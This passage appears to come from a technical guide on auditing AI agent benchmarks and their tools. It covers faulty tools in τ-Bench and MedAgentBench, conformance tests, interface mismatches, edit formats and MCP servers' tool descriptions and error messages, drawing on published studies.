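A better fix is to carry out the requests. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses the same server software but gives each task its own container and server, and its tools create real orders in the simulated record. At 90 seconds per start, giving a container to each of the 150 MedAgentBench tasks that require changes to the record would add under four hours per model if the tasks ran one after another, and much less in parallel. MedAgentBench now has a second version, with a revised prompt and a memory of past failures. *Medmarks* (2026) includes this version in its suite of medical tests.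 Anyone who uses the second version should send one POST request and then look for the result on the server.

### The cabin upgrade in τ-Bench Airline

In τ-Bench Airline, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin charges the customer but leaves the ticket in its original cabin, so an agent that does everything right can fail. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so a customer who wants a different flight must first upgrade to economy. A careful agent that checks the reservation after calling the upgrade tool still sees a basic economy ticket and, following the policy, refuses to change the flight, while a less careful agent trusts the tool's success message, changes the flight and may pass.

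In this case the fault lowers the score of the more careful agent but may not hurt one that doesn't check what the tool did. For example, τ²-bench's airline tasks compare the agent's final database with the one the reference solution produces. If the agent and the reference solution use the same faulty tool, the error appears in both databases and the comparison finds no difference.

It is easy to attribute such a failure to the wrong cause. Kirgis and colleagues compared four reviews of τ-Bench Airline, two by people and two by models, and all four flagged the task with the broken upgrade. But one of them, Amazon's review in *SABER* (2025), attributes all 24 of its listed corrections to errors in the answer key, including one for a basic economy ticket that the agent has to upgrade before changing the flight. Correcting the answer key does not help an agent whose upgrade never takes effect.

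Dropping flawed tasks doesn't repair the upgrade tool. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version of τ-Bench Airline describes a subset of 26 of the 50 tasks. An evaluator who uses this subset should still test the tool if any of the 26 tasks needs it.

### How much the audit shows

Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools in four tests and confirmed seven tool defects. They also confirmed that MedAgentBench's grader relies on the success message. The seven defects can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because the researchers included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench for defects they already knew about and chose some of the other tools by hand.

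AgentDojo is the only test for which they went on to examine every tool that changes the state. At least five of these 25 tools behave differently from their descriptions. That is a lot for a widely used test, but the figure is the share of tools, not of affected tasks, and it covers only AgentDojo.

People found seven of the eight original faults by reading code, and a simple automatic search of the code found the other one. The program that calls the tools and compares states mainly confirmed what the researchers already suspected. The only new fault it found was in `cancel_calendar_event`, one of 12 tools that the researchers had selected before auditing any of them.

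They also planted 51 artificial defects in real tools. The program detected 11 and missed 33, and the remaining seven ended in errors or could not be scored. It found five of the seven phantom effects, but only one of the eight partial effects and none of the eight broken invariants. For 29 of the 33 missed defects, the contract had a suitable clause, but none of the test calls produced a difference in behaviour. Some of these defects may have had no effect. A tool that passes such a test may therefore still be faulty, particularly if the test tried only a few calls.

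False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 of the program's alarms in the experiment with planted defects were correct. The researchers also gave it five harmless cases designed to look like defects, and it wrongly flagged two. In one, the test call set a reservation's number of bags to its existing value. Nothing changed, so the program flagged the tool as ignoring the argument.

The audit shows that tools in published tests can differ from their descriptions, but not how many published scores are wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo in September 2026, so evaluators should check whether their version already has the repairs.

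### When is a simplification harmless?

Every simulated environment leaves things out, and some omissions, such as the lack of real aeroplanes in a test airline, are not defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is harmless exactly when the agent is told of it. This rule is practical because evaluators don't have to guess what the developers intended, and a mismatch can be repaired by correcting either the code or the description. MedAgentBench clearly breaks the rule, because its shortcut appears in the paper but not in anything the agent reads.

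The tool `cancel_reservation` in τ²-bench cancels a booking but does not make the seats available again. In one check, a flight had no free seats after a cancellation with the published tool and three with the repaired tool. The developers knew about this, because the code writes a log message that releasing seats is not implemented, but the agent never sees the log.

It is unclear how the rule applies here. Nobody told the agent about the missing step, so the simplification is not harmless. But the clause about seats depends on the log message, and the tool does not contradict anything the agent was told. Bellibatlu and colleagues count this as a finding, though not one of their main ones. They do not fault a similar tool, `update_reservation_flights`, which also leaves out an update to the flight database, because no text the agent can see describes that update.

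The missing step does harm only in some tasks. It makes no difference if a customer just wants to cancel and get a refund. But suppose a family wants to give up three seats on a full flight so that their relatives can book them. An agent that knows how airlines work would cancel the booking, search for the seats and find none. It would fail because it relied on the ordinary meaning of "cancel", even though it was told nothing false.

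A sentence in the tool's description disclosing the missing effect would let the agent warn the family before it cancels, but the relatives still could not book the seats. Because disclosure is not always enough, the evaluator should also check whether any task depends on the missing effect, including effects that a sensible user would take for granted.

Telling the agent what a tool does also doesn't make clear to readers what a score means. If MedAgentBench told agents that it does not carry out their requests, the test would be fair to them, but its action success rate would still count requests, not completed actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately limit their rule to what the agent is told.

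### Writing a conformance test

Checks should start with the tools that change the state. *SABER* found that only about 14% to 18% of the steps in customer-service runs changed the state. Getting one of these steps wrong reduced the odds of success by 57% to 82%, compared with 7% to 15% for other wrong steps. These figures describe agents' mistakes, but a faulty tool that makes the wrong change probably does similar damage.

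Searching the code is cheaper than running it. The automatic search that Bellibatlu and colleagues used looks for five patterns:

- a function that changes the state and always returns the same success message
- a check that someone has turned into a comment
- an argument that appears only in a log or a message
- a test such as `if recurring:` that skips false, zero or empty values
- a pair of tools, such as book and cancel, where one changes a field that the other never touches

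The search found 14 of the 17 places in the code where a fault had been confirmed and raised nine false alarms. It will probably do worse on new code, since some of its patterns were designed after these faults were found.

The evaluator can then write a short test for each important claim. The Python example below checks two claims about `refuel_data`. The evaluator has to supply the helper functions, such as `fresh_environment` and `snapshot`, for the test in question.

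```python
def test_rejects_suspended_line():
    env = fresh_environment()
    before = snapshot(env)
    result = call(env, "refuel_data", customer_id="C1003",
                  line_id="L1009", gb_amount=40)
    assert is_error(result)
    assert snapshot(env) == before

def test_adds_requested_amount():
    for gb in (1, 3):
        env = fresh_environment()
        line = find_active_line(env)
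        before = extra_data(env, line)
        result = call(env, "refuel_data", customer_id=line.customer_id,
                      line_id=line.line_id, gb_amount=gb)
        assert not is_error(result)
        assert extra_data(env, line) == before + gb
```

In the version of τ²-bench that Bellibatlu and colleagues audited, `test_rejects_suspended_line` would fail at `assert is_error(result)`, because the tool reports success.

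The choice of values matters more than the number of tests. Identifiers must belong to records that exist in the environment, or the tool may reject the call before running the faulty code. New values should differ from the current ones, so that a working tool has something to change. If an argument can be false, zero or empty, the evaluator should also test that value.

`snapshot` should read the database directly, not through the tool under test. For some claims, the evaluator also needs to check the environment through the agent's other tools. For example, a cancelled AgentDojo event is correctly marked as cancelled in the database, and the fault shows only when another tool lists the day's events.

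After repairing a tool, the evaluator should rerun the reference solutions before testing any agents. Stored answer keys may contain the old tool's mistakes, in which case the grader would reject correct results.

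## Checking whether a tool behaves as the model expects

A tool can do exactly what its description states and still cause a capable model to fail. Suppose a tool starts a new shell for every command, and an agent runs `cd src` to enter a folder and then `ls` to list the files in it. The second shell starts in the project's top folder, so `ls` lists the wrong files and the agent reports that the file it needs is missing. A conformance test would not find this kind of problem, which is called an interface mismatch.

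### Where expectations come from

Models learn from large amounts of text in which people use standard programs, such as bash for running commands and `grep` for searching files. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends building agents from tools that Claude already knows, such as bash, even though bash was not designed for agents. But this familiarity can also cause errors. If a test's own search tool is called `grep` but accepts only a word and a folder, a model will probably add options such as `-r` and `-n`, and the tool will reject them.

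Developers also train models on particular tool formats. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the change between two versions of a file as a *unified diff*, the format used by the version-control program Git. In more than half of cases, GPT-4.1 instead used V4A, a format OpenAI had trained it to produce. Only 34% of its answers led to the correct file, but this rose to 76% when the researchers described the unified format in the system prompt.

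A description can also cause new mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues gave models the same description for another task, which required them to apply a diff and write out the resulting code. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, because it often wrote a diff instead of the code. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 70% to 5%. These models are now old, but an evaluator who rewords a description should still recheck the tasks that already worked.

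The third source of expectations is the run itself. If a file viewer shows a line as `22: return total`, the model may later ask the edit tool to replace `22: return total`, which isn't in the file. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin examined 20 failed edits and found line numbers in the quoted text of about eight. The post calls this a model bug, but a viewer that prints line numbers next to the code makes the mistake more likely. Kimi K2 made a similar mistake when it copied the format of earlier call identifiers in the conversation.

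### Common mismatches

The forgotten working directory is one of several mismatches that recur across tests. The table gives invented examples of six others.

| Mismatch | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative path | Edit `src/app.py` after `cd tests` | "File not found", because the tool looks in `tests/src` |
| Exact text match | Replace `x=1` with `x=2` | "No match", because the file contains `x = 1` |
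| Output cut without notice | `search("timeout")` | 50 matches, with no sign that there are 212 |
| Ambiguous empty result | `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | No output, whether or not the file contained 8080 |
| Opaque identifier | `get_file(id="b81f4c7e")` | "Not found", because the model got one character wrong |
| Misleading argument name | `send_message(user="Jane")` | "Unknown user", because the tool needs a number |

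**Working directory.** *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, the deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent, runs each command in a separate process, so a `cd` does not carry over to the next command. The model can work around this by writing `cd src && ls` as one command. Evaluators can search transcripts for commands that consist only of `cd` and check what the agent did next.

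**Paths.** A relative path such as `src/app.py` depends on a starting folder, which may differ between the shell and the edit tool. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that a model made mistakes with relative paths after the agent had left the project's root folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, such as `/repo/src/app.py`, and says the model then used it flawlessly, but gives no error rates. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the coding agent OpenHands instead uses its prompt to warn the model not to assume that a path from the user is relative to the current folder. A model can overlook such a warning late in a long run, whereas a tool that rejects relative paths catches each one immediately.

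In Anthropic's edit tool for SWE-bench, the model gives the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. This prevents edits in the wrong place, but the model has to reproduce the old text exactly, including the spacing. nwyin tried ignoring small differences in spacing, but this rescued none of the 20 edits, out of 134, that had failed without it. About 11 of those 20 quoted text that was not in the file at all, which looks like the model's own mistake.

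**Truncated output.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends that a shortened result suggest a next step, such as a narrower search. Without a notice that results were cut, an agent that has to rename a function with 212 uses may change the 50 it can see and miss the other 162.

**Empty results.** *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) replaced empty output with a message that the command had run successfully and produced no output. The agent then knows that the command ran, but after the `sed` command in the table, it still can't tell whether the file changed. Showing the changed lines would settle both questions. A success message can also be uninformative. Rombaut found that Agentless, another of the 13 coding agents, answers every edit in one of its modes with "File is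 successfully edited", whatever the model wrote, and applies the edits only afterwards.

**Identifiers.** Anthropic reports that replacing long random identifiers with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks. An agent that chooses a shorter result to save space may have to call the tool again if that result omits an identifier it needs. In one of Anthropic's examples, a tool for the chat program Slack can return a detailed result of 206 tokens or a concise one of 72, but only the detailed one includes the identifier needed to fetch the replies to a message.

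An argument called `user` could take a name, an email address or a number, so Anthropic suggests calling it `user_id`. Misusing a tool doesn't always cause an error. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse until Anthropic improved the tool's description. Those searches would all count as successful calls, so an evaluator who looks only for error messages would miss the problem.

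### The SWE-agent study

Yang and colleagues introduced the term *agent-computer interface* for the commands an agent can use and the format of the computer's responses. They argued that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interfaces. For example, a person can skip irrelevant lines on a screen, but every line takes up space in a model's context and may distract it.

The agent SWE-agent adds a few commands to the Linux shell. Its search command lists matches only if there are 50 or fewer. Otherwise, it returns a message requesting a narrower query. A viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time, along with the number of lines above and below. The edit command replaces a range of lines and then displays the result. It also runs a *linter*, a program that checks code for errors, and discards edits that introduce serious ones. To save space, SWE-agent shortens all but the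 last five command results to one line each.

The researchers then removed or changed one part at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edit command without linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
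| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The agent did worse with the search that showed one match at a time, like the search in editors made for people, than with no search commands at all. A person usually stops after finding the right match, but the agent tended to step through every match until it ran short of money or context.

With 300 tasks per version, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so the smaller effects in the table, from the linter, the shortened history and the worked example, could be due to chance. Comparing results task by task would reduce the error somewhat. The 7.7-point drop without the edit command is much harder to explain by chance, but that command combined an easier way to change lines, a view of the result and the linter.

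Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent outperformed a plain shell agent by 10.7 percentage points (18.0% of tasks solved against 7.3%), but only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt in that comparison. The gap was 7 points when both agents had the example (18.0% against 11.0%) and 9 points when neither did (16.3% against 7.3%).

Editing remained difficult even with the new commands. On the full test of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit. Agents that started an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt. A language model classified the unsolved runs from the smaller test by cause, attributing 23.4% to a series of failed edits and 52.0% to a fix that was wrong or too narrow. So most of these runs would probably still have failed with a perfect edit tool.

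All of this evidence comes from models that are now old. The ablations used only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers had designed the interface around that model.

### Comparing edit formats

Editing a file is a good test of how much the interface matters, because the same change can be written in several formats. In *search-replace*, the model writes the old text and the new text. In a unified diff, it writes a header such as `@@ -20,5 +20,7 @@`, followed by the changed lines and the lines around them. This header means that the passage starts at line 20 and grows from five lines to seven. Anthropic points out that the model has to give these numbers before writing the new code. *SWE-Tester* (2026), a project that trains models to write tests, chose search-replace because models often struggle with precise line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) attributes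 the errors to the fragmented form of diffs and proposes rewriting whole blocks of code instead.

Glukhov and colleagues compared formats on 1,000 real edits in five programming languages. The models received both versions of each file, along with a description of the format and an example. The table shows the share of answers that produced exactly the right file.

| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search-replace |
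|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |

The edit format can reverse a ranking. GPT-4.1 nano beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 27 points with unified diffs and loses by 61 with search-replace. With 1,000 edits, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the reversal.

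Wrong line numbers do not fully explain the poor results with diffs. The researchers' software ignored the numbers unless it needed them to resolve an ambiguity, and search-replace still did better for most models. Removing the numbers made the GPT models perform worse. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help a model put its changes in order, and that a header without them is unfamiliar because most diffs in training text include them.

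The experiment tests only how well models write an edit. The models did not have to find the bug, could not retry after an error and did no reasoning beforehand. In normal use, an agent can often recover from a rejected edit, so the effect on finished tasks may be smaller.

In February 2026, the security researcher _can1357 tested 16 models as agents with three edit tools in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. The researcher planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and ran the models on 180 tasks, three times each. The tools were OpenAI's patch format, search-replace and the researcher's own *hashline*, which shows each line with a short tag, such as `2:f1` for line 2. To edit a line, the model gives its tag instead of repeating the old text.

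OpenAI's format did worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% with this format to 68.3% with a different tool. An evaluator who tested it only with OpenAI's format would have concluded that it could hardly program. The tasks exaggerate the effect, though, because each description almost states the fix and leaves the model little to do except edit the file.

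Differences between two formats that both suit a model are much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, which _can1357 reports as 5 points above Google's own method. In the small retest, which used three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages, nwyin found no clear winner between hashline and search-replace. The published percentages correspond to 143 successes out of 180 for search-replace and 136 for hashline, a difference that chance could easily explain.

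The retest concluded that the choice of model matters far more than the edit format. That fits its data, but it left out OpenAI's patch format, which had caused the largest losses in the first test. According to the retest, the first test also gave agents feedback from a code checker, which may have interacted with the format. Both results are compatible with the view that an unfamiliar format can ruin a score, while the choice between two workable formats usually changes it by a few points.

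### Do stronger models still need familiar tools?

Special tools seem to matter less as models improve. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with only a bash tool and an edit tool. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes removing all the advanced tools from the company's coding agent, which left Claude Sonnet 4.5 with bash, read, write and edit. The score changed very little. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did best after the company removed its custom tools.

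A scaffold that helps one model can hinder the next. Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished its work too early as it approached its context limit, so the company added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this habit, and the resets had become a burden. Smaller models may still need the help. In the study of harness design for coding agents, for instance, the smaller Nemotron more often failed before finding the right file when it had no predefined tools.

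But the experiments with Claude removed unfamiliar tools and kept only bash and `str_replace_editor`, a search-replace tool. According to bloop, Anthropic had fine-tuned the model to use exactly these two. The results therefore don't show how a strong model copes with an edit tool it does not know.

There is some evidence that models cope less well with unfamiliar tool formats. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that GPT-5 does best with `apply_patch`, OpenAI's format, while Claude models favour search-replace. Some coding agents already allow for such differences. Rombaut found that OpenCode chooses between these two formats according to the model, and that Aider has 13 edit formats for the same reason. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 on its own format. The evidence here for GPT-5 and Claude comes from companies that build on the models, and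 they give few numbers.

How results reach the model still matters too. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output with code before reading it, the model's accuracy on the web research test BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The change gave the model a new ability as well as a new interface, so the gain can't be attributed to familiarity.

As models get stronger, their need for helpful extras seems to shrink more than their need for tools in a familiar form. A fixed scaffold probably favours OpenAI's models if it is built around `apply_patch`, and Claude if it is built around search-replace. The models in these comparisons date from early 2026 or before, so an evaluator should test newer ones rather than assume they share these preferences.

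### Testing a second interface

The best test of a mismatch is to keep the *backend*, the code that does the actual work, and offer the model another way to call it. In this example, both versions of an edit tool use the same function, `replace_once`, to change the file:

```python
def edit_relative(path, old, new):
    return replace_once(os.path.join(START_FOLDER, path), old, new)

def edit_absolute(path, old, new):
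    if not os.path.isabs(path):
        return "Error: use an absolute path, such as /repo/src/app.py"
    return replace_once(path, old, new)
```

1. Define misuse before looking at the results. Here it could be any path that leads to an error or to a file the agent did not intend. Include calls that succeed but do the wrong thing.
2. Make the same edits through both versions with a scripted agent and confirm that the files end up identical.
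3. Run the model on the same tasks with each version. Keep the prompt, limits and model settings the same, and change only the tool and its description.
4. Compare the share of calls that were misuse and the share of tasks that succeeded.

| Misuse | Success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The mismatch was lowering the score |
| Falls | Unchanged | The mismatch is real, but agents recovered from it or failed for other reasons |
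| Unchanged | Unchanged | The form of the tool is probably not the problem |
| Unchanged | Rises | The second version may give the model extra help |

The second version should offer the same information and abilities as the first. If only the second version checks the code for errors, as SWE-agent's edit command does, a gain could come from the check. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports that better tool definitions predict better tool use when the model is kept fixed, but the improved versions also had clearer roles and more background information, so the tool definitions may not have caused the improvement.

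Misuse is usually easier to measure than success, because each run contains many calls. Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of an edit tool with 100 runs each, and each set of runs contains 1,000 edits. With the second version, misused edits fall from 120 to 20 and successful runs rise from 40 to 46. The fall in misuse is far too large to be chance, even if some runs account for many of the mistakes. The six extra successes could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference in success rate is about 7 percentage points. The evaluator could conclude that the first version confuses the model, but would need several times as many runs to measure how that confusion affects the score.

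Evaluators can save money by testing only tasks on which the agent misused the tool, provided they rerun those tasks with both the old and new versions of the tool. Comparing the new version's runs with the original failures would make almost any change look like an improvement, because some failed tasks succeed on a second attempt anyway.

Repeating the test with another developer's model also helps. If misuse falls for both models, the original interface is probably confusing in itself. If it falls for only one, that model's training is a more likely cause, and the original interface put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

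## Checking tools served over MCP

An agent can use several Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers at once, and the scaffold puts all their tool definitions into one prompt. The author of a calendar server has probably never seen the mail server used alongside it, and neither author knows which model will use their definitions. Each server can therefore pass its own tests while the combination makes a capable agent fail.

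Many servers also do little more than offer the functions of a web *API* (the interface through which programs use an online service) as tools. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, cite a count in which 92% of 116 official servers did this. An API suits a developer, who reads the documentation once and keeps state in code. To find one customer among 2,000, a developer writes a loop that fetches every page of the list and keeps only the match. An agent that calls the same function has to read every page, remember its place in the list and copy the customer's identifier into the next call.

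### Microsoft's survey of servers

Microsoft's 2025 survey *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* covered 1,470 servers from two public registries, excluding duplicates and servers that were empty or did not start. A program listed each server's tools, and GPT-4.1 planned calls that would try every tool at least once.

| Property | Typical value | Extreme or total |
|---|---|---|
| Tools per server | Four or fewer on most servers | 256 |
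| Length of a successful result | 98 tokens (median) | 557,766 tokens |
| Levels of nesting in a tool's arguments | 2 (median) | 20 |
| Tools that share a name with another server's tool | – | 775 |
| Results without an error flag that described an error | – | 3,536 of 5,983 |

Microsoft uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when it has them together. Its example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that can already use GitHub through a browser and run Git in a terminal. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives it a third route. If an agent switches branches in the browser and then runs the tests in the terminal, it tests the wrong branch because the terminal is still on the old one. All three tools work as described, so each would pass a contract test.

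The survey counts conditions that make interference more likely, but does not measure how often it makes agents fail. Microsoft considers the average server quite reasonable, and the trouble comes from outliers and from combinations of servers.

### Definitions and results that fill the context

Most MCP software puts complete tool definitions and results into the model's context, which leaves less room for the task and the model's reasoning, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains. Users quoted in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens. MCP instructions made up 40% of that, so they used roughly 4,700 tokens before the agent had done anything.

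A current model has room for that many tokens, but a long list of tools also makes it harder to choose the right one. At the time of Microsoft's survey, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20. GitHub's server alone had 91. Adding a second server with 40 tools would exceed the limit, so the scaffold would have to leave some out.

MCP does not limit the length of a result either. Microsoft measured the results of 1,312 tools and found that 16 tools returned more than 128,000 tokens on average, the entire context of some popular models at the time. Another 88 would fill a context of that size within ten calls. A tool can therefore work well at the start of a run and cause a failure later, when its accumulated results have pushed the instructions out of the context.

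### Similar names and nested arguments

When Microsoft did its survey, MCP had no formal way to mark which server a tool belongs to. The most common shared tool name was `search`, which 32 servers used. If an agent connects to two of them, a call to `search` does not identify the server. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, then stops with an error, while Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a prefix to each name.

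*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) counts 7,894 cases of repeated tool names in a collection of 10,831 servers. A repeated name does harm only when one agent connects to two servers that use it, so neither this count nor Microsoft's is a failure rate.

Tool names that are similar but not identical, such as `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`, cause no error, and the model has to choose by the descriptions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues) found that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it over its competitors. When two search tools compete in a test, the score therefore depends partly on how each server's author worded the description.

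Deeply nested arguments are another legacy of APIs. In this invented example, both calls create a page called "Minutes":

```text
create_page({"parent": {"type": "page", "id": "p7"},
             "properties": {"title": [{"text": {"content": "Minutes"}}]}})

create_page(parent_id="p7", title="Minutes")
```

The nested call gives the model more chances to misplace a field or forget a bracket. Microsoft cites a test by Composio, a company that hosts MCP servers, in which flattening the arguments improved tool-calling performance by 47%.

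### Vague descriptions

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, such as whether it states the tool's purpose, limits and arguments. An average score below 3 on any point counted as a defect. At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions, and official servers did no better than volunteers' servers.

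The 97.1% figure overstates the problem, because a short, clear description of a simple tool can count as defective. One of the six points is whether the description includes examples, and another is whether it has at least three or four sentences. The 56% that did not state the tool's purpose clearly are more worrying. *From Docs to Descriptions* also found 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for an argument, which is harder for a model to notice than a missing explanation.

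Hasan and colleagues compare two definitions of `get_historical_stock_prices`, a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance:

| Part of the definition | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Share | `ticker`, such as "AAPL" | Same |
| Length of time | `period`, one of 11 values from `1d` to `max`, with the note "Either Use period parameter or use start and end" | No such argument |
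| First date | Mentioned in the note but not defined | `start_date`, in the format yyyy-mm-dd |
| Last date | Mentioned in the note but not defined | `end_date`, in the format yyyy-mm-dd |
| Spacing of prices | `interval`, with a list of valid values | Same |

Suppose a user asks what happened to a share last March. With the poor version, the model has no date arguments it can rely on, so it may request two years and receive about 500 daily prices when it needs about 20. With the better version, it can request the month. But even the better version doesn't mention that the tool needs two different dates. When Hasan and colleagues requested a single day, the tool returned nothing, and a model could conclude from this that nobody traded the share that day.

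### What rewriting the descriptions achieved

Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six fields, and ran four models, all now old, on the tasks.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
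| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67%. Of the 24 combinations of model and field, 13 improved and four got worse. Judging by the percentages, three of the four declines were one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web search tasks, but the researchers had also replaced the search server, which may have caused the decline.

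The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions. For the other three models, they took the original scores from the earlier MCP-Universe paper, so other changes between the two studies could have contributed to the differences in results. Qwen3-Next solved 13 more tasks with the rewritten descriptions (p = 0.02) and took fewer steps on average. The best-controlled comparison therefore supports the gain in success but not the increase in steps.

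The step counts are also hard to reconcile. The study reports that 74% of tasks took more steps with Qwen3-Next after the rewriting. For the overall average to fall by 2.5 steps, the remaining tasks would need to have saved more than 12 steps each, on average.

Longer descriptions are not necessarily better. Qwen3-Next's context was too small for the full descriptions, so it received only each tool's purpose, usage guidelines and limits, and it still improved. Leaving out the examples made no statistically detectable difference for any of the models.

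### Errors that do not show what to do next

After a failed call, an agent has to decide whether to retry, change the arguments or stop, but one search tool in Microsoft's survey returned only "error: job". In the same survey, 59% of the results without an error flag described an error, so an evaluator who counts failed calls by the flag would record those calls as successes. The 59% figure probably overstates the problem in normal use, because many servers required a login that the researchers did not have.

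In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) deliberately caused 21 failures on ten servers. The table shows how many of these failures gave a client each kind of information, first from the structured fields alone and then with the message text included.

| What the client could determine | Structured fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
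| The general response, such as correcting the request or logging in | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What to repair, such as one argument | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when repeating the call is safe | 0 | 0 |

A scaffold that automatically retries failed calls usually can't distinguish a bad date from an expired login, because the difference appears only in the error text. A model that reads the text is much more likely to distinguish them. But neither can determine whether repeating the call is safe. For example, if a payment tool times out after the money has left the account, a retry sends the payment a second time.

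Mehan's sample is small and contains only failures that were safe to cause. Ten were calls to tools that do not exist, seven had arguments of the wrong type, three had invalid values, and one lacked a login. The sample included no timeouts or rate limits, where advice about retrying matters most. Mehan also classified all the messages alone.

Xu and Wu studied error messages that give advice a developer can follow but an agent cannot. They collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular servers, and 949 of them recommend a next step. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 recommended steps are to run a terminal command, change a configuration file or open a web page, and many agents can do none of these.

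To measure the effect, Xu and Wu replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, up to a chosen call and made that call fail. They then continued from the same saved state with different error messages. The agents could use only the task's own tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent recovered and completed its turn.

| Failure | Advice in the message | Mean of five OpenAI models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
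|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | None, only the cause | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| Expired login | Run a terminal command | 45% | 58% | 6% |
| Expired login | Call the login tool | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| Rate limit | "Wait before retrying." | 6% | 4% | 11% |
| Rate limit | Wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% | 78% | 89% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra recovered about equally often when the message gave only the cause, but when it included the terminal command, Astra's recovery rate was 52 points lower than GPT-5.5's. In 48 of its 68 failed runs with this message, Astra left the repair to the user, even though it had a login tool. An evaluator who compared the two models on a server with such messages would conclude that the newer model is much worse at using tools.

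The rate-limit result depends heavily on the set-up. The agents could not wait, and a repeated call succeeded immediately. Asking the user to try again later would often be sensible with a real service, but here it counted as a failure. The agents recovered in only 5% of runs when told they had reached a rate limit, compared with 59% when the message was just "Operation failed."

The wording of the error message made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument or a wrong unit. For every message tested, the recovery rate stayed within four points of the rate for "Operation failed." Evaluators should therefore focus on errors about logins, permissions and rate limits.

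Better wording would not always help with logins either. The server had a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of the 62 cases. In the other 50, the evaluator has to log in before the run, or the agent can't do the task through the server.

Evaluators usually can't edit other people's servers, but they can change a message before the model reads it. Xu and Wu had a small model, GPT-6 Luna, delete the advice and keep the cause, which raised the recovery rate after the terminal-command message from 45% to 82%. Evaluators who change messages should report it, because the score no longer shows how the agent copes with the server's original messages.

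### Faults that developers report

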